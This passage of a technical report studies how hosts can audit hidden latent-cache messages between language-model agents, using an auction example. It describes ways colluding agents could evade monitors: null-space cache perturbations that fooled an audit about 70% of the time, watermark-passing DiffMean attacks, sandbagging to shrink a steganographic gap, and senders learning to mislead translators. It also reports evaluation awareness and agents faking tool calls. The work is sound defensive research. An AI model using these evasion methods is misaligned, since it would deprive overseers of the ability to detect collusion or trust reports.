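messages. Researchers who study hidden data in images call this the square root law, because the amount that a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the amount it sends. With ε at 0.005, leaking the 20-bit price limit takes 40,000 messages. Sending a hundred times as many messages allows only ten times as many hidden bits.

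Cachin's bound also applies to vectors, because its proof requires only two probability distributions. The square root law depends on assumptions that may fail for latent messages. It assumes that the observer knows how common each type of message normally is, but a planner's cache contains about 100 million numbers, and no host will collect enough examples to learn their joint distribution. It also assumes that messages are independent or nearly so, whereas caches from one auction build on each other. Most importantly, it assumes that the code leaves some trace. The sender studied by Pandey and colleagues, which chose among ordinary messages by their hash, left almost none. When the trace is exactly zero, the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to the number of messages.

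The sender's tokens and weights determine what an untampered cache contains, apart from rounding differences, so a host can recompute the cache and detect even slight tampering in transit. This check would not detect a code trained into the weights, because the recomputed cache would contain the code too.

A sender can also evade a detector that reads only part of a message. The reader built by Wang and colleagues uses four layers of the cache and compresses each group of positions to 512 numbers per layer. This compression is a linear map f, so any change δ with f(δ) = 0 has no effect on the audit score. Wang and colleagues attacked their own audit with full access to the models. In about 70 per cent of cases, changing the cache by 1 per cent of its size made the receiver give the attacker's answer without raising an alarm. Keeping the compression secret or reading every layer hardly helped.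 The 93.1 per cent therefore applies only to substitutions by a sender that isn't trying to get past the audit.

### What an informed reader gains

Because nobody knows the normal distribution of a model's reasoning, Anwar and colleagues define steganography by its effect on decisions. Their auditor gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know any code. Let U(*Z*) be the best expected success at some task with the message *Z*, and U(∅) the best without it. The usable information for each reader and the steganographic gap are

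I_rec = U_rec(*Z*) − U_rec(∅), I_sen = U_sen(*Z*) − U_sen(∅), Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing Δ by I_rec gives the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can access. Suppose the task is to judge whether the client would pay more than €800,000. The message raises the bidder's accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent, but a clean copy's only from 50 to 55. The gap is 40 points, so about 89 per cent of the bidder's 45-point gain requires the code. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it matters to the decision, so this definition catches the "bid low" signal that a capacity limit would let through.

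Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to reason about coin flips in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. The gap was 0.92 of the message's usefulness when the sentinel could not decode any of the words, and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the sender. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and revealed the decision through its tone. The gap was not positive in this case, because any capable model can infer the decision from the tone.

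The auditor must be able to replay the message and test the responses safely, and the effect has to appear during the test. A host can usually meet these conditions with latent messages. Choosing the sentinel is harder. A different model may fail to use a cache only because its vectors are arranged differently, which would look like a secret code. A clean copy of the receiver is the natural choice because it avoids this problem, but it can also read an ordinary cache, as the receivers of invented facts did in the swap tests. If the planner's cache exposes the whole client file to any copy of the model, the gap between the receiver and the sentinel is zero. The measure can therefore find codes, but the host still needs labels or a leakage test to find secrets that any copy can read.

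The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in written reasoning but left the digits alone. The sentinel could still use the scrambled reasoning to solve maths problems, but not to tell whether the model had mentioned being evaluated. A receiver that suspects a test can also shrink the gap by doing badly on purpose.

Showing that a model has learned a code requires a control in which the sender has nothing to hide. In the 2026 conference paper *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, Bright Liu trained Qwen3.6-27B, which mixes full attention with layers that keep a running summary, to pass itself one hidden bit. The model recovered the bit perfectly in all ten training runs. In controls where the sender could not see the bit but still received rewards, accuracy was 0.550, close to guessing, so the reward alone does not explain the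 model's success. Liu did not test a detector and does not claim that such a code would evade a sentinel or arise without training.

### Watching behaviour alone

An auditor outside the host, or the operator of a marketplace whose agents belong to different firms, may see only messages, tool calls and their timing. Ghanem proposes a detector for such cases. It estimates the mutual information between agents' outputs and the outcome over many runs, and checks whether the outcome would look the same if the agents' identities were shuffled. It also looks for unusual wording, timing and sequences of tool calls. A second program repeatedly rewrites the colluding agents' code to evade the detector.

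Nobody has yet measured how well this works. Ghanem's paper states that every number in its results tables is an illustrative placeholder. Its bound on detection still holds because it rests on a proof. The paper also predicts that detection fails below a certain rate of hidden bits per round, and that tools would lower this rate. But by the paper's own definition, tools should raise the rate, because they give colluders more places to hide the same bits. For any code that leaves a trace, the square root law also implies that the rate shrinks as the auditor watches for longer.

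Agents' behaviour can also look coordinated when they have exchanged no messages. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidding agents from different firms that share a foundation model and never communicate. Each agent's bids look competitive on their own. Suppose two bidders each offer €600,000 or €800,000 with equal probability, and the higher bid wins and is paid. If they choose independently, the seller receives €750,000 on average. If they always choose the same figure, the average falls to €700,000, although each bidder still offers each figure half the time.

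An auditor who checks one bidder at a time will find nothing wrong. Comparing the bidders would show that their bids move together, but not why, because two copies of one model can react to the same public data in the same way. The host can narrow down the cause by blocking latent messages in a simulated auction. If the bids still move together, the agents do not need the latent channel to coordinate.

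## Translating latent messages into text

An alert shows the host that a message looks unusual or changed the bids. Before stopping the auction, the host would want to know what the planner told the bidder. Researchers have trained models, called verbalisers, to describe another model's internal vectors in words. These descriptions read fluently, so people can easily trust them more than the tests justify.

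### Messages that produce the same beliefs

The problem is older than language-model agents. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied small neural networks that learned to play cooperative games by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same junction. The networks developed their code during training, so there were no translated examples to learn from. However, people had played the same games, sending each other messages in English. The researchers matched each vector to the English phrase that would leave a listener with the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

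Let *xₐ* be what the speaker sees and *x_b* what the listener sees. A listener who knows how speakers choose their messages can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each situation is after message *z*:

β(*z*, *x_b*) = p(*xₐ* | *z*, *x_b*).

The score of *z*′ as a translation of *z* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting beliefs, averaged over the situations in which speakers would use these messages:

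q(*z*, *z*′) = average of D( β(*z*, *x_b*) ‖ β(*z*′, *x_b*) ).

If the score is zero, a listener would learn the same thing from either message. The translator picks the phrase with the lowest score.

Suppose the client's price limit is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and the bidder's beliefs after each message are as follows.

| Message | Low | Medium | High | Divergence from the vector (nats) |
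|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's vector | 10% | 10% | 80% | – |
| "Bid high" | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.12 |
| "Take your time" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.46 |

The translator picks "bid high". Suppose human advisers say "take your time" in 60 per cent of auctions, whatever the limit. A translator that chose the phrase people use most often in the same situations would pick that one, although it carries no information about the limit. Andreas and colleagues used this simpler rule as a baseline.

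They also proved that matching beliefs limits how much reward a listener can lose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the divergence q is at most D, a listener who acts rationally on the translation loses at most √(2D) on average. The guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. It allows a loss of 0.49 for "bid high", and guaranteeing a loss below 0.05 would require a divergence under 0.00125.

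Andreas and colleagues matched beliefs instead of actions because a false translation can produce the right action. In their example, a listener must choose a lever based on whether a shape is large or small, but understands only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The shapes are a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides and a large shape with few sides. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever every time, but it is false because the hexagon has many sides. Translating it as "many" is accurate, but the listener may then pull the wrong lever. They preferred "many" because they wanted people to understand the agents.

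In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations a translated message came from. It was right 57 per cent of the time with belief matching, 45 per cent with the baseline and 50 per cent with random phrases. It was right 77 per cent of the time with messages that people had written. Translation worked much better in a simple colour-naming game, where the listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with human descriptions.

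This method needs a model of how likely the agent is to send each vector in each situation, and it chooses from a fixed list of phrases. That is feasible for two cars at a junction but not for a planner that may have read any document. But the planner's vectors come from a model that learned from human writing, and a copy of that model can already put some of their content into words, writing whole sentences instead of choosing a phrase.

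### Asking questions about hidden states

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its hidden states. The prompt gives the number of the layer that the hidden states came from, then a placeholder for each one, then the question. In the auction, the host might ask, "Will the client pay more than €800,000?" After the oracle's second layer, the system adds each hidden state **v** to the oracle's own hidden state **h** at the matching placeholder:

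**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same magnitude as **h**, so hidden states from different layers are all added at a suitable size. The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about hidden instructions that an assistant had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the hidden states. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 processor.

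The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. One model played Taboo, a game in which it gives clues to a secret word without naming it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another model, which followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that rely only on conversation with the model.

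Training an oracle on the agents a host wants to monitor may not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) compared three kinds of oracle on Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B, each hiding one of five words. The kind trained on the Taboo models themselves did worst.

| The oracle learned from hidden states of | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
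|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models trained only on the game and willing to give clues. That may be why the first oracle scored so far above the 21 per cent reported by Karvonen and colleagues, whose Taboo models were trained on data that was 90 per cent ordinary conversation. The oracles' scores differed less with models trained to refuse questions about the secret, but the matching oracle still had no reliable advantage.

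The secret word was still detectable inside the oracle that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle took in the word and learned not to report it. They tested only five words and one base model, but the finding matters for a host that trains an oracle on its own agents' traffic. If the planner's messages already contain a code when training starts, every training example will contain it, and the oracle may learn not to report it.

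### Describing a hidden state well enough to rebuild it

An oracle answers the question it is asked, so a host that does not suspect a code is unlikely to find one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. They made two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one hidden state **h** in place of a word's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy that ends at the layer **h** came from, reads only *z* and computes a vector R(*z*). Training makes this vector as close as possible to the original by minimising

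L = average of ‖**h** − R(*z*)‖².

The usual score is the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²),

where **h̄** is the average hidden state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies, the text became gibberish while the score rose. So they first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser when the reconstructor's output was close to **h** and to penalise it for moving too far from its earlier style. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

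To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The autoencoder's best-known result is evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states suggested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts that the model believed it was being evaluated. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote this. In real coding sessions, the descriptions suggested this belief in 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

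In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model has read, and training did not make these less frequent. Claims about the general theme are right more often than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring positions is more likely to be true. So a description of the planner's hidden states might correctly mention a confidential budget but give the wrong figure.

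### Do verbalisers reveal more than the input text?

A hidden state usually retains much of the text that produced it, so a verbaliser could recover that text and answer from its own general knowledge, without learning anything about how the other model had used it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an earlier version of the oracle's training method. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.64 on average both when it answered from hidden states and when it read the original text. Ministral-8B scored 0.61 from hidden states and 0.68 from the text.

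Li and colleagues also trained a model to turn Llama's hidden states back into text. Another copy of Llama, given only this reconstructed text, again scored about 0.64. In further tests where the verbaliser and the model it was reading knew different facts, the descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge. The Taboo results show that verbalisers can recover information that is not in the input, since the secret word was in the model's weights but not in its prompt. A test can show this only if its answers are not in the input text and cannot be inferred from it.

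Recovering the input is useful in itself to a host looking for leaks, because it shows whether the client's file can be read out of the planner's message. But a verbaliser may fill in a plausible price from general knowledge. A host can test for this by running mock auctions with random price limits and counting how often the description gives the right one.

A host can also remove what two messages have in common before asking for a description. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of each Taboo model on the same prompt. An autoencoder trained only on the original model then described the differences, and its descriptions named the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

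They also tested whether descriptions follow this arithmetic in general, using analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions included the expected word in 80 to 87 per cent of cases and almost never included the subtracted one. In the auction, the host could give the planner two files that differ only in the limit, subtract one set of hidden states from the other and ask for a description of the difference. This would work best if both limits had the same number of tokens, so that the later positions lined up.

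### The right conversation with the wrong details

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats the verbaliser as a speaker in a communication game. During training, its only listener is the reconstructor, which has to rebuild one vector but never has to choose between a true account and a false one, as an overseer must.

For each of about a hundred real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of different aspects. It then wrote up to eight rivals to each account by changing one or two details. A judge, also a language model, read the autoencoder's description of one hidden state near the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted best. The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account. Because a judge can sometimes spot the true account from the wording alone, Denamganaï repeated the test with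 descriptions from other conversations and called the result the floor. The gain is then

(score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the description achieved only 12 per cent of the possible improvement over the floor.

| What the judge reads | Gain, original wording | Gain, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 91.8% |
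| Autoencoder's description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Autoencoder's description, Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 25% |

The same descriptions worked well for identifying the conversation they came from. When the competing accounts were true accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 using Qwen's descriptions. In the auction, the host might therefore learn from a description that the planner's message concerns a warehouse and a confidential budget, but not whether the limit is €840,000 or €740,000.

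An Activation Oracle's answers gave a gain of 19 per cent on Gemma. This was a hard test for the oracle, because Denamganaï prompted it only to describe the text and used a layer it had not been trained on.

An overseer who has the transcript can answer all of these questions without a verbaliser. Denamganaï therefore added a test whose answers are not in the transcript. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, for example that a professor favoured option D. The hint changed some of its answers and made no difference to others. A simple probe on the hidden state just before the answer could partly distinguish the two cases, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions. None of the 465 descriptions at that position mentioned the hint, and judges that read them gained at most 8 per cent. The result for Gemma was the same, although its probe did better, with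 AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.76. The autoencoders' descriptions might have mentioned the hint at another position, but Denamganaï chose the position where the probe on Qwen worked best.

A better reconstruction score would not guarantee better descriptions. Suppose a verbaliser swaps "bid high" and "bid low" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the vector. The rebuilt vectors, and so the score, are the same as before, but a human reader is misled every time. Denamganaï proves this for any consistent relabelling σ. The verbaliser V becomes σ∘V, the reconstructor becomes R∘σ⁻¹, and together they compute

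(R∘σ⁻¹)∘(σ∘V) = R∘V.

In practice, too, an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well from untrue descriptions. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder's training from implausible descriptions. Its final reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard one.

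Private codes do not seem to explain the poor results in the communication game. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the Gemma autoencoder distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own, although neither did it well. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage with its partner's descriptions, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can pick out a hidden state without explaining what the state does. They prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 seemed to represent Texas internally when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model output "Sacramento". If the explanation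 had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

The autoencoder's results also allow weaker interpretations. A hidden state that seems to mean "this is a test" may only represent that the prompt looks artificial, since it would rise and fall in the same experiments either way. This objection does not apply to the Russian case, where the researchers found the faulty training data. A description can suggest where to look, but the host needs other evidence before acting on it.

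### From one model's hidden states to a message

In the oracle and autoencoder experiments above, the verbalisers read hidden states that a model had computed for its own use. Andreas and colleagues translated messages between agents, but the agents were small networks playing games. The audit by Wang and colleagues reads caches that language-model agents send each other, but it only scores the host's expected answers and doesn't produce its own description.

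The planner's message may be a whole KV cache. An autoencoder describes one hidden state at one layer, so for a cache of 1,400 positions it would write up to 700,000 tokens per layer, or about 25 million for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much more than ten thousand tokens of transcript, even at a single layer. The cache also contains keys and values, not the hidden states that these verbalisers read. A host that has the planner's input as well as the cache can run the model again to get the hidden states.

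Even describing every position separately could miss information spread over several of them. Suppose the planner sets one number at position 1,100 and another at position 1,200, each positive or negative with equal probability. If the signs agree, the bidder should bid low. Either number alone gives no information about the instruction, so accurate descriptions of each position could still omit it. An oracle can read several hidden states together, but someone would have to ask about the right ones.

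The meaning of a message also depends on the receiver. The 2017 criterion defines a vector's meaning as what the listener would conclude from it, but oracles and autoencoders are designed without a receiver. If someone has trained the bidder to treat one direction in the planner's vectors as "bid low", a verbaliser made from a clean copy of the model would have no basis for reporting that meaning. A verbaliser from another model family would do even worse. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, while Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84.

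The host could instead build the verbaliser from the bidder's own weights, and there is some evidence that this helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an autoencoder from a model trained to exploit its graders' biases. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about those biases, although the study was not in the autoencoder's training text. Work by Bersia and Gaintseva gives reason for caution, because training a verbaliser on a tampered model's hidden states may also teach the verbaliser to leave the secret out.

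A sender may also learn to mislead the translator. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the firm rewards the planner when its translated messages look harmless. The planner might then learn to put the signal in parts of the message that the translation leaves out. An autoencoder with a score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained. If "bid low" accounts for 1 per cent of the variation, omitting it from the description lowers the autoencoder's score by only about 0.01.

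Small changes to a cache could already get past Wang and colleagues' reader. Keeping the translator's output out of the agents' training would remove one source of pressure to evade it, but would not stop someone with a copy of the translator from training the planner against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can find it in the model's vectors.

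### Putting the translation in place of the vector

The 2017 criterion suggests a check that does not depend on whether a description sounds right. If the translation gives the bidder the same beliefs as the vector, the bidder should act the same way with either. The host can run a swap test in which the translation T replaces the planner's message M, and compare the probabilities of the possible bids *a* over many simulated auctions *x*:

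G = average over *x* of D( p(*a* | M, *x*) ‖ p(*a* | T, *x*) ).

A bidder that ignores all messages would pass this test, so the host also needs to run it with no message and with the translation of a message from another auction. The host should paraphrase T before the bidder reads it. Otherwise, a code in the wording could produce the agreement.

A bidder trained to receive vectors may handle text badly. The host can then use a reconstructor to turn T back into a vector and insert that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar while a model was writing a couplet. They took the description of the hidden state at the end of the first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the vector and replaced the original with it. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse". In Claude Opus 4.6, the replacement did not change the rhyme, possibly because the plan was spread over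 several positions or mattered more at another layer. So a failed substitution does not prove that the translation left something out.

Andreas and colleagues tested behaviour by replaying recorded human games to an agent, with the people's messages translated into vectors. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents using their own vectors scored 1.93, but unlike the recordings, their partners could respond to them. An overseer needs the reverse test, with vectors translated into words.

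Suppose the translation reads "Open at €600,000, raise by €10,000 and stop at €780,000", and the bids match closely in thousands of auctions with different limits and strategies. This is good evidence that the translator captures nearly everything in the messages that affected those bids, evidence the host could not get from a reconstruction score. The host can also stop sending the vector and deliver only the text, as at a text checkpoint.

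If the vector is still passed on, the match does not prove that the translation is complete, a limitation of any swap test. The planner's cache may also contain the client's limit of €840,000, which does not affect the bids but could reach the clerk. The translation may also be false and still produce the right behavior, like "few" for the hexagon. If it reads "The client will pay at most €780,000", the bidder stops at the right price, but the host is wrong about the client's limit.

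A small average can hide a large difference in a few auctions. If G is 0.005 nats and the difference is spread evenly across auctions, the probability of any particular bid changes by at most 5 percentage points. But G is also 0.005 if the divergence is zero in 999 auctions and 5 nats in one. In that one auction, the bidder could drop out 99 per cent of the time with the vector and less than 1 per cent of the time with the translation. The host would notice this only by checking the results for each auction.

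## Records, integrity checks and outside review

Suppose the auction goes badly, and three months later the client asks whether the bidder knew the price limit. Swap tests, leakage estimates and translations all require the planner's message, so the firm can answer only if it kept the message or can rebuild it. If the client doesn't trust the firm, an outside reviewer must also be able to check that the message is genuine.

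### What to record

A useful record of a handoff lets a reviewer rebuild the message, confirm that nobody has replaced it since, and connect it to what the receiving agent did.

| What the host records | Example from the auction | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Digests of the planner's and bidder's weights and of any adapter | A cache has meaning only for the model that computed it |
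| Software and hardware | Version of the serving program, type of processor | Both can change the last digits of the numbers |
| Inputs | Every token the planner read or wrote, with its reader label | To recompute the cache |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | One seed per agent | To rerun the bidder's choice |
| Sender, receiver and time | Planner to bidder, 14:02:07 | To trace a chain of handoffs |
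| The message or its digest | Positions 1–1,400, all layers | To check that a cache is the original |
| The action that followed | Bid number 3, €640,000 | To compare what the bidder received with what it did |

A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. A common version is 32 bytes long, and changing even one bit of the data produces a very different digest.

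The host's software should write the record when it inserts the message into the receiver's cache. Agents shouldn't write it, because some agents in the July 2026 incident faked tool calls in their transcripts. Including in each record an exact time and an identifier that links the message to the next action would save investigators from reconstructing both, as METR had to do with the times.

### Storing the cache or recomputing it

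A Qwen3-8B cache takes up 147,456 bytes per token, so a 2,000-token message takes about 295 megabytes. Agents that exchange a thousand such messages an hour would fill about 7 terabytes a day. The 2,000 tokens themselves fit in 8 kilobytes, and the model can read them again in one parallel pass, usually in under a second on a data-centre processor. Storing only the inputs and recomputing a cache when someone asks for it would therefore take far less space.

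The recomputed cache will often differ slightly from the original. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258,

because the format has no number between 256 and 258, and 257 rounds down. Processors usually add in a more precise format, which makes such differences smaller but does not remove them. The order can depend on the type of processor, the software version and how many other requests the server was handling at that moment.

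A digest is therefore good for checking a stored cache, but it will reject an honest recomputation that differs in a single bit. The host can avoid this by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of every sum, usually at some cost in speed. Otherwise it has to keep the original cache M and accept a recomputed cache M′ if the two are close enough:

‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖ ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε must be small, because Wang and colleagues made a receiver give the attacker's answer by changing its cache by 1 per cent. But rounding a single number to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 per cent, and each layer builds on rounded results from the layer below. The host would have to measure how much honest reruns differ before it could tell whether any tolerance separates them from an attack.

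Replay is harder still when the sender reasons in latent steps. If a log shows the planner wrote "780", a replay can insert that token, which removes any small error in choosing it. In LatentMAS, each step's hidden state becomes the next step's input, so an error in the first of 80 steps affects all later ones. The host can prevent this by saving the vector that enters the model at each step. For Qwen3-8B, 80 of these vectors take about 0.66 megabytes, compared with 11.8 megabytes for the cache entries they produce.

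A practical compromise is to keep the inputs, step vectors and digests for every message. The host can keep full caches for a week, or longer if the receiving agent has fewer permissions than the sender, as with the planner's caches. If agents forward inherited caches, the host needs to store only the entries each agent adds.

Digests also help an outside reviewer. If the firm sends its digests to the reviewer every day, it can't later replace an embarrassing cache with a harmless one, because the new cache wouldn't match the digest. The reviewer can choose records at random and ask to see their caches. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

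But the firm could have recorded a false cache from the start. The reviewer can check for this by recomputing the cache from the inputs and by running the bidder on the recorded cache to see whether it makes similar bids. If the recorded bids are very unlikely given the recorded messages, the bidder probably received something that is not in the record.

### A watermark inside the cache

A host may want to check a message for tampering before the receiver uses it, especially if the two agents run on different machines. *KVMARK*, published in November 2026, proposes a fragile watermark, which is a faint pattern in the cache's numbers that should break if someone alters them.

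Each agent has its own secret key. At every layer, a hash function uses this key to choose 16 of the 128 entries in the key vectors and 16 in the value vectors. It also produces a sign σ, either +1 or −1, for each chosen entry, which varies with the position and the attention head. The sender's software then adds a small amount α with that sign to the entry *v*:

*v*′ = *v* + ασ.

The signs are balanced, so without the secret key the additions look like noise. A verifier that has the key multiplies each marked entry by its sign:

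σ*v*′ = σ*v* + α, because σ² = 1.

The original part, σ*v*, now has a random sign and mostly cancels out over many entries, while α always has the same sign. The verifier measures how closely the result matches a constant pattern, and averages this over the layers and over keys and values. The score would be 1 if the entries contained only the watermark, and about 0 without it. A cache passes if it scores above 0.01.

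Beheshti and Xu tested this on a LatentMAS chain of four Qwen3-4B agents. In 1,500 handoffs, every watermarked cache scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by between −2.0 and +1.2 points, which is within sampling error. For a 14-token cache on a consumer graphics card, adding the watermark took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154. *KVMARK* states that both times grow in proportion to length. If so, adding and checking the watermark on a 2,000-token cache would take about 54 seconds in total, far longer than the handoff is likely to save. Most of this time is spent generating the signs in Python, and faster code could reduce it considerably.

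The results for altered caches are much less reassuring than the reported 100 per cent detection rate. The DiffMean attack alters a cache by adding the average difference between caches from attacked and normal runs.

| What the verifier receives | Score | Team's accuracy on GSM8K | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched cache | 0.307 | 92.4% | Yes |
| Cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% | Yes |
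| DiffMean on keys and values, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8% | Yes |
| DiffMean on keys and values, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% | Yes |
| Random noise in keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% | Yes |

Beheshti and Xu count a tampered cache as detected if the watermark is still present. But under their own rule, a cache with the watermark passes, so the receiver would have used all of these caches. A higher threshold would catch the random noise but would not solve the problem with DiffMean. At strength 2, that attack ruined the team's answers and still left a higher watermark score than harmless rounding did.

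The scores for individual layers are more informative. When Beheshti and Xu added noise to the values in 17 of the 36 layers, the scores fell in exactly those 17. But their test compared each altered cache with its own clean copy and averaged the results over 500 cases. A host checking a single message has no clean copy, and if it had one, it could compare the two directly without using the scores.

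The watermark is better at showing where a cache came from. A forger without the key can produce a passing score only in rare borderline cases. If the key also depends on the question, an attacker can hardly ever reuse an old cache. Only 1 of 500 replayed caches passed, compared with all 500 when the key was fixed. A host can also check the planner's watermark several handoffs later, because each agent adds to the cache without changing earlier entries. When the second agent ignored its input and made up a new cache, the planner's watermark was missing in 497 of 500 cases.

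An ordinary keyed digest is better than the watermark for detecting changes in transit. The sender computes it from the cache and a secret key, and changing any bit makes the check fail. *KVMARK* cites a system by Brito and Baquero that used such digests, accepting all 774 unaltered messages and rejecting all 295 altered ones. A keyed digest of just the planner's entries would also show whether a later agent had discarded them. The watermark's main advantage is that it survives rounding. It doesn't survive the removal of cache positions, so a host that compresses messages by removing positions would get false alarms.

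### An unaltered message can still be harmful

An integrity check confirms that a message arrived as the sender made it, but doesn't assess what the sender put in. If the planner's cache contains the client's price limit, a matching digest confirms that the bidder received the limit intact. The check would also pass a message containing a "bid low" code that someone had trained into the planner's weights.

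Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent will pass every check they describe if it reads its input and uses its own key properly, even if the content it produces is biased. A host should therefore not treat a verified message as an approved one.

### Opaque serial depth

A company may refuse to show outside reviewers its caches or reveal how its models work, but it could still report a number that indicates how much its models can compute without writing readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes such a measure.

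They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that can run side by side don't add to each other's depth, so the measure captures how many steps have to follow one another. The depth of a function *f* is then

Depth(*f*) = the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*.

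The size limit rules out a giant table of precomputed answers. To find the opaque serial depth, an analyst marks the points where the system produces something people can read, such as a token. For each such point *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes it from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(*f*ᵤ).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

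| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in pairs, ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in pairs | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Running the network ten times leaves its opaque serial depth at 9 if it writes a readable result after each run, but raises the depth to about 90 if it feeds each result back in a form nobody can read.

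Real models are far deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, since finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible. The result also depends on the rules for counting operations. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) allows more general operations and gets only 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. A company should therefore report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated under the same rules.

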